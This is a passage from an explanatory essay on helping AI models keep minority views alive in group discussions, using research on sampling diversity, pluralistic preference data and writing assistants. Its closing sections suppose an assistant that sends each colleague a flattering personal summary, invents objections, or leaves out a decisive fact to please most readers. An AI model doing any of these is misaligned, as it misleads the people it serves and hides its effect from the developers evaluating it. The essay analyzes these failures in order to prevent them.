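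Newer tests suggest the probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers a model could give. After twenty answers to simple questions, a small Llama model scored 66.7 percent on coverage either way. GPT-4o scored 67.2 percent with the plain request and 62.3 percent when it also had to state probabilities. A committee can therefore probably get most of the benefit by asking for a list.

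Developers can also change the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes resetting the parameters in some of a tuned model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, to their pre-tuning values. In all three model families tested, this gave the most varied answers to open-ended questions while keeping most of them correct, even when the researchers also asked the model for several answers with probabilities. A committee that uses a commercial assistant can't do this, because only the developer can change the model's parameters.

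A list of answers helps most when a group has overlooked an option that anyone could have thought of. It can't reveal the late deliveries if only the sixth colleague knows about them. The stated probabilities can also reflect how often people write about something, as they did in the example with US states. If the assistant gives "the supplier may deliver late" a probability of 8 percent, that may describe how common the objection is in similar texts, which is weak evidence about this supplier.

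### Showing raters a real choice

Preference tuning can only teach a model preferences that raters had a chance to express. Suppose each draft of the supplier summary has a 5 percent chance of mentioning the late deliveries, and a rater sees four drafts. There is an 81 percent chance that none of the four mentions them. Even if the raters care a great deal about reliable delivery, the developer could learn nothing about that preference from their choices.

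Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found this problem with values. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among answers to everyday requests, such as one from someone struggling with a loss. The answers differed in whether they appealed to tradition or secular reasoning, or in whether they emphasized self-expression or security. People's preferences varied widely within each country. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 models, whose answers in English leaned almost entirely toward secular reasoning and self-expression. Only 41 percent of people's scores fell within the range the models covered.

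When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one was traditional in only 15 percent of cases on average, and at least one emphasized security in 30 percent. When the model wrote all four together, with the instruction to "represent diverse values", those figures rose to 60 and 53 percent. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

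This made a large difference to what models could learn. The researchers trained models to favor each of the four values in turn. The trained models fit the intended value better than the originals did about half the time when the answers used for training were written independently, which is no better than chance, and about 70 to 90 percent of the time when they were written together. Answers that one model wrote together were also better training data than answers that 21 models wrote separately. GPT-4o both labeled the training examples and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the models learned GPT-4o's idea of each value, but not that people who hold those values were happier with the models.

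The researchers used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a public set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared requests, so a developer can see, for example, that raters split six to four, instead of treating the four as mistaken. Raters also explained their choice in 44 percent of the comparisons. The data are useful for a consultation assistant, which needs information about what different citizens might want. But they can't determine how the assistant should respond when those citizens are in the same conversation. A developer could use the same data to train an assistant that presents both sides to everyone, or one that infers which side each user is on and presents only that side.

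### Choosing drafts that keep the writer's position

Röttger and colleagues also tried to stop assistants from making people's opinions seem more extreme. In a follow-up experiment, 769 new writers listed their reasons for an opinion, an assistant wrote a paragraph from each list, and 2,543 readers rated the results. Without any intervention, the assistant's paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale than their own paragraphs did.

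Röttger and colleagues first added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position. The distortion was still 6.2 points, and any reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The instruction may have helped slightly, but it didn't solve the problem.

They then trained two reward models on readers' ratings from the main experiment. One predicted how readers would perceive the position in an AI-written paragraph. The other used a writer's list of reasons to predict how readers would perceive a paragraph the writer had written alone. The assistant used verbalized sampling to write several drafts, and the system kept the draft whose predicted rating was closest to the one predicted for the writer's own paragraph. If the predictions were 60 for the writer's own paragraph and 74, 68 and 63 for three drafts, the system would keep the third.

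Choosing the less extreme drafts reduced the distortion to 3.4 points, less than half its original size. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. Changes that writers liked had also shrunk, with the assistant's boost to apparent confidence and clarity falling by about 27 percent each and its boost to apparent knowledge by 17 percent. Readers tend to see extreme writers as confident and clear, so it is hard to reduce one impression without the others.

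Nearly half of the paragraphs still beat the writer's own in a direct comparison, so the method remains usable. The greater difficulty is that a company that selects its models by user preference would tend to reject this version, even though most writers dislike the idea of seeming more extreme. A company that relied only on ratings would likewise tend to reject the fuller summary, because of the five colleagues who rated it lower.

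A similar selection step might help with group summaries. For each draft, a model could predict whether readers would understand every member's position as that member described it, and the system could keep the draft with the smallest error for any member. Röttger and colleagues worked with individual writers, so testing this would need a new experiment with groups.

### Arranging the conversation

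Members can help protect dissent without any change to the assistant's training by writing down their views before it says anything. But committing to a preference has the drawback seen in the hidden-profile experiments, so it may work better to ask members what they know that others might not, along with or even before asking what they would choose. The sixth colleague could then report the late deliveries without having to oppose the contract.

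An assistant that summarizes a discussion should name who raised each minority point, for example by writing that a named member reports three late deliveries and that nobody has checked this yet. The others then know whom to ask and how much evidence there is. Attribution can expose someone who is junior or unsure, so the assistant could ask her privately whether to use her name. If she declines, it can write "one member has heard" and still keep the point in the discussion.

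When a group agrees quickly, the assistant can ask what would change people's minds or point to a fact that nobody has discussed. Both use material the group already has, whereas a devil's advocate may have to make up an objection. Experiments with assigned devil's advocates have had mixed results. If the assistant has neither a question nor a fact of this kind to offer, it should stay silent.

Groups can also use several models or give each writer two specialized assistants, which preserved some variety in the writing experiments. In a meeting, someone still has to make sure each assistant's contributions reach the others.

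### When protecting dissent goes too far

An assistant that gives every position equal space can create false balance. Suppose five colleagues estimate that a delivery system will cost $100,000, and a sixth says $160,000 because she counted one invoice twice. The average of the six estimates is $110,000. If the assistant reports "two views, $100,000 and $160,000" and treats them alike, it steers the group toward the midpoint of $130,000, which is further from the right figure than the average. Checking the invoice would help more than presenting both numbers carefully.

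Sorensen and colleagues raise this danger for Overton pluralism and suggest stating how much support or certainty each position has, though they note that models were not good at this in 2024. The assistant also needs to keep support and certainty separate, because five colleagues who repeat one sales brochure have more support than a sixth who disagrees, but not necessarily more evidence.

Rewarding assistants for variety can also lead them to invent dissent. An assistant might add "some members worry about quality" to a summary when nobody has mentioned quality. In a meeting of six, someone would probably notice, but in a consultation of 10,000 people, officials could spend weeks on a concern that no citizen has. An assistant asked to speak for an absent group may also misrepresent it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can lead models to stereotype people and flatten their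 views, so a simulated warehouse worker may just make the complaints an office worker would expect. Developers can reduce the problem by requiring every objection in a summary to link to the message it came from, and by labeling anything the assistant has added as its own suggestion.

Private flattery is harder to notice because it scores well on most of the obvious measures. Suppose the assistant sends each of the six colleagues a personal summary. The five get the version without the late deliveries, the sixth gets the version that includes them, and everyone rates their summary 6. The average is then 6, higher than for either shared summary, and the lowest rating is also 6, so even a rule that protects the least satisfied member would choose this arrangement. The summaries also vary, and each fits its reader's opinion. But the five may never learn that the supplier delivers late, and the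 sixth may believe that her colleagues read about it and didn't care.

The six colleagues still disagree, but they no longer benefit from it. A developer who tests the assistant on one user at a time would see only six satisfied people. To detect the problem, the developer would have to ask each colleague afterward what the others know and why they disagree.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

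OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the October 29, 2026 version organizes this guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Care includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected.

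Human agency is a good reason to mention the late deliveries, since the five colleagues can't make an informed choice without knowing about them. Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach, is harder to apply because five users want a short summary that lets them finish, while the sixth wants the group to stop and look. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. This order of authority doesn't settle whose intent should count, because all six colleagues are users.

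An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a principle called "Seek the truth together". *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". An assistant can follow this guidance and still steer a group without an agenda, by leaving out an awkward fact to please most of its readers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The supplier summary is a difficult case because brevity, the wishes of most users and the interests of one user conflict.

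Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants Claude to behave. In a passage quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to be "unbiased and even-handed", to engage respectfully with a wide range of perspectives, and to lean toward balanced information on political questions. For a citizens' panel on asylum or taxes, this amounts to something like Overton pluralism. It gives less guidance for a discussion of a supplier contract, where the neglected point is a fact about late deliveries rather than a political view.

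These documents state what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, adding a paragraph to the prompt with an instruction to preserve writers' positions made little difference, although a document that shapes training could have more effect. Either company could test its models on transcripts in which one person reports a decisive fact and the rest ignore it. It could then count how often the summary includes the fact, credits the right person and indicates whether anyone has confirmed it.
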